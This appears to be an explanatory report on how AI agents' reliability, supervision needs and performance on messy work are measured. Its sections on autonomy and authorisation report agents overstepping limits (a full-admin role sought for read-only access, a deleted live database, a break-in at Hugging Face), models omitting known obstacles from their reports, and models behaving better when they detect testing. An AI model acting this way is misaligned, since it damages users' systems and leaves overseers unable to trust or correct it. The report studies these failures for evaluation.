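Under the model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that can do a day's work may be unable to do two days' work just by continuing. If it has a 50% chance of completing Monday's part of a task and the same chance for Tuesday's, it has only a 25% chance of completing both.

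It also gives the horizon at any other success rate p as T₅₀ × log₂(1/p). The table applies this formula to an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, roughly the figure news reports give for GPT-6 Astra.

| Required success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | Horizon if T₅₀ is 40 hours | Doublings behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.32 | 13 hours | 1.6 |
| 90% | 0.15, or about 1/7 | 6 hours | 2.7 |
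| 99% | 0.0145, or about 1/70 | 35 minutes | 6.1 |
| 99.9% | 0.0014, or about 1/700 | 3.5 minutes | 9.4 |

The last column shows how many times the 50% horizon must double before the stricter horizon is as long as the 50% horizon is now. The 99% horizon is about three and a half years behind if horizons double every seven months, and less than two years behind if they double every 3.6 months.

### Does the rule fit METR's results?

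If the hazard is constant, every agent's 80% horizon should be 0.32 times its 50% horizon. Ord tested this on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and found a ratio of 0.25, which he considered close enough given the noise in the data. Figures for three other models come from METR's 2025 estimates, some of them as recorded by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon under a constant hazard | Actual ratio |
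|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 19 minutes | 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 minutes | 20 minutes | 28 minutes | 0.23 |
| o3 | 92 minutes | 20 minutes | 30 minutes | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 25 minutes | 44 minutes | 0.18 |

METR has since revised some of these horizons, but all four ratios are below the 0.32 that the rule predicts. The wider range of models that Kwa and colleagues studied had ratios between about 0.17 and 0.25. For Claude Opus 4.6, Barry's figures imply a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of a little over an hour, while the rule would have predicted nearly four hours for the latter. Careless failures on very short tasks explain part of that gap, since removing them almost doubled the 80% horizon.

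Differences between tasks can explain the rest, even if the hazard is constant within each task. Suppose a suite contains equal numbers of hard and easy tasks, and an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on the hard ones and eight hours on the easy ones. Its overall success rate falls to 80% at about 20 minutes and to 50% at about 91 minutes, almost exactly o3's figures. The hard tasks cause most of the early failures. At four hours the agent solves 71% of easy tasks and fewer than 1% of hard ones, so its overall success rate falls more slowly from there.

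Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. But after others fitted more flexible curves to the data, he concluded in February 2026 that the hazard probably does decline as a task goes on. If so, an agent that had survived the first few hours of a long job would be less likely to fail in the next few. Zhao shows that the curves can't support this conclusion, because the same curve could come from agents whose hazard falls, stays constant or rises during each task, depending on how much the tasks differ.

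Repeated runs contain more information. If the hazard is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task of the same kind, because both require two hours without a failure. This holds for hard and easy tasks, so it also holds for any mixture of them. If the hazard falls during a task, the agent is less likely to fail in the second hour of a long task than in the first hour of a new attempt, so a single task has to be more than twice as long to be as hard as succeeding twice at the shorter one. If the hazard rises, the single task can be less than twice as long.

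Zhao applied this test to METR's runs. For the typical leading model, a task only had to be about 1.3 to 1.4 times as long, which suggests a rising hazard. Zhao's main analyses found no convincing evidence of a falling hazard for any model. Zhao also cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría, in which the horizon for four successes in a row was 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. A constant hazard would make it four times shorter, so this result also suggests a rising hazard.

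This evidence for a rising hazard is suggestive at best. In the newer version of METR's data, the result disappears for all ten leading models when Zhao uses only tasks that people completed while being timed. Even a firm result could have another explanation, because METR never runs the same task at several lengths. Its eight-hour tasks may be more than eight times as difficult for AI as its one-hour tasks, even if the agent's risk of failure stays constant as it works. To separate the two explanations, Zhao suggests giving agents shorter and longer portions of the same task, several times each.

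The constant-hazard model is still a useful rule of thumb, but it overstates the 80% horizon by a quarter to three-quarters for the models in the table, and nobody has tested it at 99%.

### Small errors in long runs

The same arithmetic applies to steps. If an agent gets each step right with probability a, and any mistake ruins the task, its chance of success drops to 50% after ln(0.5)/ln(a) steps:

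| Accuracy per step | Steps until success falls to 50% |
|---|---|
| 98% | 34 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.5% | 138 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 |

An agent that improves from 99% to 99.9% accuracy on single steps can complete tasks ten times as long. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, argue that short tests can therefore make progress look slower than it is, because the gain on single steps looks small.

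They also tested whether accuracy stays the same throughout a long run. Agents can fail long tasks because they can't work out what to do, so they gave models the plan and the knowledge they needed, leaving only the execution. Accuracy per step still fell as the number of steps grew. This was partly due to what they call self-conditioning, in which a model makes more mistakes when the text it is working from contains its own earlier mistakes. Bigger models were no less prone to self-conditioning. Letting models reason before they answered reduced it and let them execute much longer tasks in one go.

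A small rise in an agent's error rate can greatly reduce the number of steps it is likely to complete. Suppose the error rate starts at 0.1% per step and rises by 0.01 percentage points with every step, reaching about 1.1% by the hundredth. The chance of success then falls to 50% after about 110 steps, instead of 693 at a steady 0.1%. Self-conditioning is one way the error rate could rise during a task, as Zhao's results hint.

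The calculation is too pessimistic about agents that notice and repair their mistakes. An agent that errs on 1% of steps but fixes nine out of ten errors before they do harm does as well as one that errs on 0.1% and fixes none. The constant-hazard model fit the agents of early 2025, which Ord took as a sign that they were poor at recovering. People's success rates fell more slowly with task length. About half succeeded at tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard would predict about 0.4% success at 12 hours, but more than 20% succeeded. People may have been better at recovering from mistakes, though Ord notes that a mixture of stronger and weaker workers would produce the same pattern.

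### Is 50% too low a bar?

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that METR's best-known chart doesn't measure reliable performance, because an agent only has to succeed half the time. When other commentators said that METR's tasks had become too easy for Claude Mythos Preview, Marcus replied that the same tasks would still be hard enough if METR required 80% or 95% success. He is right about 80%. At that success rate, Naam reads a horizon of four hours from METR's chart, which is well within the range of the tasks.

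The usefulness of a 50% success rate depends on whether anyone checks the work. In a comment on Marcus's article, one reader points out that such a rate can transform the work of a researcher who reviews every result and keeps the good ones, but would be a disaster for a company that sends the output straight to customers.

METR doesn't report a 99% horizon for practical reasons, mainly because it has too few sound, very short tasks. Kwa and colleagues thought their data couldn't support even a 95% horizon. The choice of curve also matters much more at 99%. For GPT-5, which has a 50% horizon of 137 minutes, the constant-hazard model gives a 99% horizon of two minutes, while METR's logistic curve, drawn through the 50% and 80% horizons, gives about half a minute. That is a fourfold difference, compared with less than twofold at 80%, and there are hardly any data to choose between the two models.

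METR also expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace, because the 50% and 80% horizons have done so. This is plausible over the long run, where the two doubling times differ by only three days, but less certain for recent models. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5, the 50% horizon grew 2.3-fold and the 80% horizon 1.7-fold. Two models with wide margins of error are too few to establish a trend, but if the gap keeps widening, a chart of 50% horizons will increasingly overstate progress on work that has to be right nearly every time.

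METR has good reasons for leaving out the figure that Marcus wants, but the omission matters just as much. An employer who needs 99% reliability can't derive that figure from the 50% horizon without a large, untested extrapolation.

### How many attempts does 99% take?

An agent that succeeds on all 20 attempts at a task might have a true success rate of 99%, but an agent with a rate of 90% would also do this 12% of the time. To claim a rate of at least 99% with 95% confidence, the evaluator needs enough failure-free attempts that an agent with a rate of exactly 99% would have at most a 5% chance of matching them. The number needed is the smallest n for which 0.99ⁿ is 0.05 or less.

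| Success rate to support | Attempts needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 80% | 14 |
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |

A single failure raises the requirement for 99% from 299 attempts to 473.

Running one task 299 times only shows how reliable the agent is on that task. To measure reliability on invoices in general, an evaluator needs many different invoices. Fifty invoices with six attempts each make 300 runs, but agents tend to pass or fail the same task every time, so those runs give little more information than 50 independent ones. In the extreme case, where the agent either always or never solves a given task, the evaluator needs 299 different tasks.

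METR's January 2026 suite has 228 tasks, ranging in length from seconds to 30 hours. Even if the tasks were independent and an agent passed them all, this would only support the claim that its success rate is at least 98.7%. Measuring a 99% horizon (the task length at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time) would require hundreds of short tasks, in addition to longer ones.

The tasks would also have to be almost free of faults. If 1% of them have a wrong answer key, a perfect agent scores 99%. The professionals METR timed failed 5% of its very short tasks, because of their own mistakes or faults in the tasks, and that is already more than the 1% failure rate that a 99% horizon is supposed to detect.

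### Measuring reliability in parts

Reliability has no standard definition. Flehmig and colleagues describe it as consistent performance over time and under varying conditions, but they then measure it with the plain success rate, which can't distinguish the steady agent from the erratic one. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, looked at how engineers certify aircraft, nuclear reactors and cars, and propose measuring four things separately:

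| Dimension | Question | How they test it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way each time? | Run every task five times and compare the results, the actions taken and the cost |
| Robustness | Does it cope when conditions change? | Reword the instructions, rename data fields, and make tools fail with a probability of 20% |
| Predictability | Does it know when it has probably failed? | Ask it after each task how confident it is |
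| Safety | How bad are its mistakes? | Have a language model look for broken rules and rate the harm |

Twelve metrics make up the four dimensions. The consistency score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. Over five runs, five successes score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because the score depends on how often the runs have the same outcome, even if that outcome is failure. The robustness score is the success rate under the changed conditions divided by the success rate under normal conditions, capped at 1.

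Predictability has two parts, calibration and discrimination. An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds on 80% of the tasks where it reports 80% confidence. It discriminates well if it is more confident when it has succeeded than when it has failed. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which results to check.

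The overall score excludes safety because averaging it with the other dimensions would hide rare catastrophes. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would get a safety score of 0.99. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it.

They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the latest. The tasks were 165 GAIA questions and the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench with no known faults. Success rates rose much more over that period than overall reliability, which improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA.

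The separate dimensions changed at different rates. Results remained inconsistent from run to run, even for the newest models. Agents tended to choose similar actions across runs but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can attempt a task in more ways. Most models handled broken tools and renamed fields well but were more sensitive to rewording, so an agent might recover from a server error and then fail because a customer wrote "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription".

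Calibration improved noticeably, especially in Anthropic's models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models got worse. Newer models also broke fewer rules. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, and serious violations were rare. But the evaluators ran each model only 130 times (five runs on each of 26 tasks), so a model with no serious violations in those runs could still commit one in about 2% of conversations.

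METR's data show less of this inconsistency, with agents usually passing or failing a task every time. METR's suite runs from three-second tasks to 30-hour ones, so many are either so easy that a given model always passes or so hard that it always fails. On τ-bench, some of the variation may also come from the simulated customer rather than the agent.

Rabanser and colleagues treat the lack of progress in reliability as separate from progress in capability. For consistency, their formula makes this partly true by definition. If an agent improves from solving every task 10% of the time to solving every task 90% of the time, its consistency score starts and ends at 0.64, falling to zero when the success rate is 50%. Its pass^5 rises from 0.001% to 59%.

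## How much supervision does an agent need?

An agent that fails one time in five can still do useful work if someone catches the failures. The attention this takes is hard to measure, partly because people confuse it with how long the agent runs without intervention or how long the task would take a person. For example, an agent might reconcile a company's accounts in 40 minutes without intervention, when an accountant would have needed five hours. It might also have counted one payment twice without anyone noticing.

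The agent ran alone for 40 minutes and did work that would have taken a person five hours. METR's time horizons use the second kind of figure. Whether it was safe to leave the agent alone depends on what a check would have changed, which neither number measures. Here, a check would have caught the double payment. A slower model might spend three hours on the same accounts and make the same mistake, yet seem more independent because it ran alone for longer.

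### Levels of autonomy

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade autonomy by what a system does without involvement from its principal, the person it acts for. They adapted their scale from the levels of driving automation. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades autonomy by the role that remains for the user.

| Level | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
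| 0 | The system acts only as the principal dictates | |
| 1 | It does one task alone, and the principal directly oversees the rest | Operator: the user runs the work and the agent helps on request |
| 2 | It does a range of tasks, but the principal must be ready to take over | Collaborator: both plan and carry out the work |
| 3 | It does most tasks, but needs input for critical decisions | Consultant: the agent leads and asks for advice and preferences |
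| 4 | It does everything in certain circumstances | Approver: the agent contacts the user only when it is blocked or needs a sign-off |
| 5 | It does everything without oversight | Observer: the user can only read the logs or shut the agent down |

Level numbers aren't comparable across scales. Lassiter and Bent also describe a scale by Morris and colleagues in which "consultant" is level 2 and refers to the AI instead of the user.

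An autonomy level can describe what an agent has permission to do, which may differ from what it is able to do. Feng and colleagues give an example in which a user asks the same agent, at every level, to explain how generative AI has affected the US economy. At level 1, the user does the research while the agent suggests search terms and summarises reports. At level 5, the agent writes the whole report using the same model and tools. Even a program that can only do sums has high autonomy if it runs all day without supervision.

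SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines a person's role by what the design expects of them, regardless of what they actually do. If a car's design relies on the driver to take over when asked, a driver who has fallen asleep still has that role. A car designed for level 4 remains at level 4 while a test driver supervises it. SAE International says that manufacturers assign levels to express what they intend, and that no set of tests could conclusively verify a level.

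Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define autonomy as a capacity, but some of their ratings depend on how people run a system. Although AlphaGo chooses its moves without help, they put it at A.3, the same level as Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, because people have to start and end its games and deal with technical problems.

Developers can also change how often an agent checks in without changing the model. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* describes suggested instructions for the model to make reasonable, reversible assumptions and keep working, and to stop only if it is blocked, the scope changes a lot, the user has to decide something, or the next action is destructive or irreversible. These instructions could change the intervention rate an evaluator measures, which is how often a person has to correct, redirect or stop an agent during a task.

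Permissions are still worth recording, because they affect how much damage an agent can do before anyone notices. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses Feng and colleagues' levels for this purpose and requires stricter controls at higher levels. But a lower level doesn't always mean much less risk. Feng and colleagues compare an agent that can earn money by itself with one that needs a single approval first. If the user simply clicks "yes", the two are about equally risky.

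### The least help that is enough

Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation" to measure how much help an agent needs. The evaluator first runs the agent on a set of tasks without help. If its success rate is below a chosen threshold, the evaluator repeats the tasks with a user who can approve or reject actions, then with one who also gives advice, and so on. The agent's level is the one at which it first reaches the threshold.

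Suppose an agent completes 62% of tasks alone, 78% with approvals and 91% with advice. It is at level 5 if the required success rate is 60%, level 4 if it is 75%, and level 3 if it is 90%. The three success rates are more informative than a single level, and publishing them would let readers choose their own threshold.

The method measures ability much more directly than a scale of permissions does, but it has limitations. The user helps only when the agent asks, so nobody corrects a mistake that the agent hasn't noticed. A helpful user may also give away part of the solution. The threshold is based only on completed tasks, so an agent could reach level 5 by doing things it had no permission to do.

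### How people supervise a coding agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) looks at supervision in ordinary use. It draws on sessions from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which the company can follow from start to finish, and on a sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. The tool calls cover more kinds of work than the Claude Code sessions, but Anthropic could only study each call separately.

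Anthropic measured the length of each turn in Claude Code, from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median was about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than about 25 minutes in early October 2025 and more than 45 minutes by early January 2026. The latter figure then fell somewhat, as the number of users doubled and people returned to work from the holidays.

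Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. One argument is that the long turns grew steadily instead of jumping with each new model, so something besides ability must have limited them. Another is that Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks of Anthropic's own staff doubled between August and December, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. These figures are encouraging, but they don't show how the agent would have done without any interventions.

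Anthropic also contrasts the long turns, which then lasted about 42 minutes, with the horizon of nearly five hours that METR had estimated for Claude Opus 4.5. It warns that the two aren't directly comparable. The gap may be small, because an agent that works seven times as fast as a person can do about five hours of human work in 42 minutes. The 45-second median doesn't show that users are holding the agent back either, since many may only want a small change.

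People supervise agents differently as they gain experience. New users auto-approve all of Claude Code's actions in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong.

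There are other possible explanations. Claude Code asks for approval by default, and some new users may not have found the setting that changes this. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks. The figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication was averaging about five a day. Such heavy users may have supervised differently from the start.

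The agent also limits its own independence by stopping to ask for clarification. It did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic can't tell whether it asked at the right moments. Still, the findings suggest that the tendency to ask too little, which Shi and colleagues saw in their tests, isn't universal.

Later figures show that the length of a run depends on the user. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but 20% of those about how to do it. Each instruction from a novice led to about five actions by the agent, compared with 12 for an expert. Experts' sessions also succeeded more often, so carelessness alone doesn't explain their longer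 runs.

### Why a low intervention rate is ambiguous

A user may rarely step in because the agent is good, because the task is easy, or because the user isn't paying attention. In this made-up example, each agent takes 1,000 actions and gets about four corrections:

| Situation | Mistakes | Share the user catches | Corrections | Mistakes left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good agent, hard tasks, careful user | 5 | 80% | 4 | 1 |
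| Weak agent, easy tasks, careful user | 5 | 80% | 4 | 1 |
| Weak agent, hard tasks, inattentive user | 30 | 13.6% | 4 | 26 |

The 13.6% rejection rate comes from an experiment in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research company paid 1,053 testers to do coding work with the agent. Once in each session, the text of an approval request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

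The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than ordinary users. Anthropic also published the result to justify a product change that replaces most approval requests with an automatic checker, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Even so, the decline over a session is good evidence that people stop reading when they have to approve too much, as Shavit and colleagues feared.

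Anthropic adds that real users approve 97% of these requests. That figure is weaker evidence, because a perfectly attentive user would also approve 97% if 3% of the commands were bad. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them, so an intervention rate depends partly on which kinds of decision users review.

Users don't always intervene to correct an agent, so counting every intervention as a failure would make the agent look worse than it is. When Anthropic sorted the reasons for interrupting Claude Code, 32% of interruptions were to supply missing technical context or correct something, and 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 7%, the user already had enough help to continue alone, and in 5% the user had changed the requirements.

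The automatic checker makes it harder to compare human interventions over time. Claude Code began using it by default for most individual subscribers and teams in August 2026, so human interventions would probably have fallen even if the model hadn't improved. When the checker blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue. Evaluators should count these blocks too, because the agent still needed supervision, even though it came from a program.

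### Staying within what the user authorised

Some agents finish the task but do things along the way that nobody allowed. Anthropic describes a case from its own offices in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control. An automatic checker stopped it. The role would have provided the billing access, so Claude would have passed a test that checked only for access.

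This kind of problem contributed to OpenAI's decision in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, the model was better than OpenAI's earlier ones at completing difficult tasks without human help, but worse than its predecessor at staying within its authorisation. It went ahead without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. It was also less honest about what it had and hadn't done. A test that counted only unaided completions would have missed these problems and shown an improvement.

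Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that there is a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", where a model gives up when it meets an obstacle. An agent that stops at every obstacle stays within scope but is of little use. A fair test therefore needs some obstacles that the agent may work around and others that it must leave alone.

Impossible tasks are especially useful for this. If no permitted action can succeed, the right response is to report failure, and any apparent success is suspicious. OpenAI built a test with difficult and impossible tasks after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without the safeguards it has in normal use, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, while GPT-6 Astra never did. This is a large improvement, although a test without violations can't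 rule out rare ones. OpenAI also notes that its alignment tests have limits because models may recognise that they are being tested and then behave better than usual.

Evaluators also have to decide what to count. Scientific American reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found 19 actions outside the intended scope in 122 runs of seven models. All 19 occurred in ten runs, and 17 were by Anthropic's Mythos 5. The share of runs with a violation (about 8%) measures how often agents overstep, while the number of actions measures how far they go once they start. Neither measures how serious the actions were. METR (2026) rates incidents separately on how far the agent knowingly exceeded the user's intentions and how deceptive it was.

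Honest reporting matters because many users read only the agent's summary of its work. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, a model OpenAI released in November. According to the card, the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. If an agent tells an accountant that the accounts balance, but not that it couldn't open one of the bank statements, the accountant has no reason to check further.

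### What a test should record

A sound test of independent work would record completed tasks, interventions, unauthorised actions and undetected errors. It would give every agent the same tasks and permissions, and repeat each task so that evaluators could also calculate pass^k.

To check whether each intervention was needed, the evaluator could copy the agent's state at that moment and let the copy continue without help in a sealed environment. The intervention was needed if the copy goes on to, for example, pay the wrong supplier instead of noticing its mistake and fixing it. Without such copies, evaluators can't tell what would have happened if no one had stepped in.

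Evaluators need a separate check for errors that supervisors miss. Experts could carefully review a random sample of finished tasks. Evaluators could also plant mistakes, as in the experiment with dangerous commands. If supervisors catch 20 of 100 planted mistakes and six real ones, there were probably about 30 real mistakes, of which supervisors missed about 24. This estimate assumes that the planted mistakes are as easy to spot as the real ones.

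Suppose two agents each attempt 100 tasks, with these results:

| Outcome | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, without help and within its permissions | 62 | 70 |
| Correct after a person stepped in | 25 | 5 |
| Correct, but with an unauthorised action | 0 | 9 |
| Wrong, but reported as finished | 3 | 12 |
| Reported as a failure | 10 | 4 |

Agent B reports finishing 96 tasks, compared with 90 for Agent A, and needs a fifth as many interventions. It also does more tasks properly without help. But in 21 tasks it either overstepped its permissions or presented a wrong result as correct, compared with three for Agent A. A company might reasonably choose B to draft reports that an editor will check anyway, and A to pay invoices.

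## Does success on neatly scored tasks carry over to messy ones?

A program can easily check whether an agent paid the right supplier, but not whether a draft report is good. Most of the evidence about agents comes from tasks like the payment, where success is clear. Real work often has what METR calls messiness, meaning features that tidy test tasks lack, such as unclear aims, other people and mistakes with serious consequences. If agents do much worse on messy work, a time horizon of a working week is a poor guide to how they would do in ordinary jobs.

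### Why tests and training favour checkable tasks

Evaluators use tasks that a program can score mainly because human scoring is slow and expensive. METR makes roughly 1,000 runs for each new agent. If an expert spent half an hour judging each run, that would take 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work. A program also applies the same standard every time, whereas experts often disagree, as they did over OpenAI's GDPval tasks. Naam argues that the need for mechanical scoring biases benchmarks towards clear-cut tasks, even within computer science.

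Training has a similar bias. Developers increasingly use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and becomes more likely to repeat the approaches that scored well. This works well in mathematics and programming, because a program can score millions of attempts. As Newsroom America notes, it works less well for vague goals and for decisions that take a long time to prove right or wrong, such as what to research next. A laboratory might wait two years to find out whether it chose well, and would then have only one result to learn from.

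Benchmarks therefore tend to contain the tasks that developers can most easily train models on, so scores may rise faster than ability at other work. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three capability measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress may not have accelerated as much on tasks that are harder to check. It found no acceleration on a version of WeirdML, the set of unusual machine-learning problems, though it had little data from before the change in pace. A program can score WeirdML too, so easy checking may not be enough to speed up progress if developers haven't trained models on similar work.

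### How METR's tasks differ from real ones

Kwa and colleagues named five systematic differences between METR's tasks and real work when they introduced the time horizon:

- **Automatic scoring.** A program has to be able to read the answer, so the tasks are less open-ended and need fewer value judgements.
- **No other agents.** Nobody else is working towards the same goal or competing with the agent.
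- **Lax resource limits.** Few of the tasks require careful use of something scarce, such as money or computing time.
- **Few costly mistakes.** The agent can usually recover from an error, whereas a person who deletes a customer's data may not be able to.
- **Static surroundings.** Little changes unless the agent changes it.

Witkin credits METR with being open about these differences but thinks they make the tasks so unrealistic that the chart is almost no help in predicting whether AI will replace workers. That conclusion would be fair if success on tidy tasks were unrelated to success on messy ones, and METR could partly test whether it is.

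Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 messiness factors and compared the ratings with the agents' results. Agents did worse on messier tasks, even after accounting for how long the tasks take people. But their success rates rose over time at a similar pace on messier and tidier tasks.

However, even the messier tasks were fairly tidy. Jaffe and Sherburn, whose own test is described below, put the average messiness score for METR's original suite at about 3.7 out of 16. Agents could improve steadily across the suite's range of messiness and still make little progress on a task that had most of the 16 features. Comparing messiness ratings with success rates also can't reveal faults that the scoring program doesn't check for, because the success rates are based on that program's results.

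### Code that passes the tests

Someone has to look at the work to find faults that automated tests miss. Suppose an agent adds a function that converts dates between formats. The function passes every test used to score it, but it duplicates code already in the project, and the agent wrote no tests or instructions for it. A scoring program would record a success, while the project's maintainers would probably send the work back.

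METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared automatic scoring with human review on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The automatic score came from tests written by the people who had originally done each task. For the human review, called holistic review, METR picked one run per task at random and judged whether the project could merge the code (add it to the official version) without substantial extra work. The reviewers looked for faults such as missing functionality and inadequate tests.

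The agents, which used models from early 2025, often wrote code that worked but was hard to use as it stood because it had too few tests, broke formatting rules or was of poor general quality. METR had spent a few hours improving the agents' instructions, mainly on testing their work and submitting it properly, so careless instructions probably don't explain most of these problems. Still, 18 tasks with one reviewed run each are too few to estimate the size of the gap.

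METR ran a much larger follow-up in 2026. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that four maintainers of three well-known Python projects reviewed 296 pieces of AI-written code for tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Five models wrote the code, the newest being GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each piece.

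The maintainers also reviewed the human solutions that the projects had adopted and approved only 68% of them, which is a reason not to treat a reviewer's verdict as the truth. To adjust for this, METR divided the agents' approval rates by that baseline, so an agent with a 34% approval rate would score 50%.

Even so, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the automatic tests. On average, their acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points below the benchmark score. Some rejections were for poor style or for damaging other code, but a meaningful share were because the agent hadn't fixed the problem. Weak tests therefore explain part of the gap, and evaluators could improve them without giving up automatic scoring.

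The effect on time horizons was larger. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes according to the tests and about eight minutes according to the maintainers. This sixfold difference is about 2.6 doublings. If horizons double every seven months, agents would need about another year and a half to reach 50 minutes by the maintainers' standard, or nine to ten months if horizons double every 3.6 months.

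This calculation assumes that both horizons grow at the same rate. The maintainers' acceptance rate rose about 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the benchmark score, though METR considers this finding statistically weaker than the gap itself. A slower rise in percentage points doesn't necessarily mean that agents are falling further behind. If maintainers always accept half of the code that passes, and the pass rate rises from 40% to 60% in a year, the acceptance rate rises from 20% to 30%. That is ten points less than the rise in the pass rate, even though passing code is just as likely to be accepted as before.

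The study may also understate how well agents would do in practice. Each agent submitted its code once, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and revises. The models are also more than a year old. Sonnet 4.5's main improvement over its predecessors was in code quality, so developers can evidently make progress on faults that the tests miss. The study is good evidence that passing tests overstated the code's usefulness in 2025, but the size of the gap could be quite different for current models.

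### Tasks that call for judgement

The judgement tasks in METR's November 2026 report, by Kinniment and colleagues, are further from automatic scoring than a maintainer's review, where the maintainer at least has a working program to look at.

In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs. An evaluation can run without errors and still be worthless, for instance because it measures something nobody needs to know or duplicates an existing test. Newsroom America, summarising an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Press accounts differ on how close the best designs came to being useful, but they agree that models did worse on this task than their coding results would suggest. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

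Anthropic found a similar weakness with TASTE, a benchmark it published in August 2026. Experienced researchers rated AI safety research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic used the ratings to make 92 pairs in which one proposal was rated higher than the other. It estimates that another researcher would choose the higher-rated proposal in 77% of the pairs. Claude Fable 5 chose it in 60%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. With only 92 pairs, chance could move Fable 5's score by about ten points either way, so the model may have been barely better than guessing.

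The only correct answers in these tests are the ones experts prefer. A model that disagrees with the researchers might have spotted something they missed, and TASTE would still mark its answer wrong. Anthropic reduced this problem by concentrating on cases where people agree, but a proposal can be popular with researchers and still fail. The only way to find out whether a proposal works is to do the research.

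### Choosing experiments

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured judgement by its results. They define research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the findings. TasteVal tests the last two by giving a model a fixed research problem and measuring how much computing time the model needs to make progress.

The tasks are secret, but Jaffe and Sherburn published one that they left out of the test. The researcher has about five billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages, full of spam, menus and cookie notices, and has to choose 500 million of them to train a small language model. The score is how well the trained model predicts clean text in all nine languages. The many decisions include how to filter out the spam and how often to repeat the small amount of Zulu.

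The model under test describes each experiment to a coding agent, which writes the code, runs it and reports the results. Every participant uses the same coding agent. This setup is meant to separate taste from programming skill. The model can use up to 40 hours of computing on one H100, a powerful AI chip, within a total of 120 hours.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and paid them to read about the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours. At least two experts then attempted each task with the same coding agent and limits, but without AI help in designing experiments. The baseline is the best attempt on each task, so it is stronger than a typical expert's result.

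If the expert's run reaches a certain score after 40 hours of computing and a model's run reaches it after 20, the model's compute multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5's multiplier averaged 2.3 over the eight tasks, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because there are so few tasks and results varied a lot between them, but all of it is above 1. Opus 5.5's runs cost $282 on average, including the coding agent and the chip, compared with $9,123 for the experts' runs.

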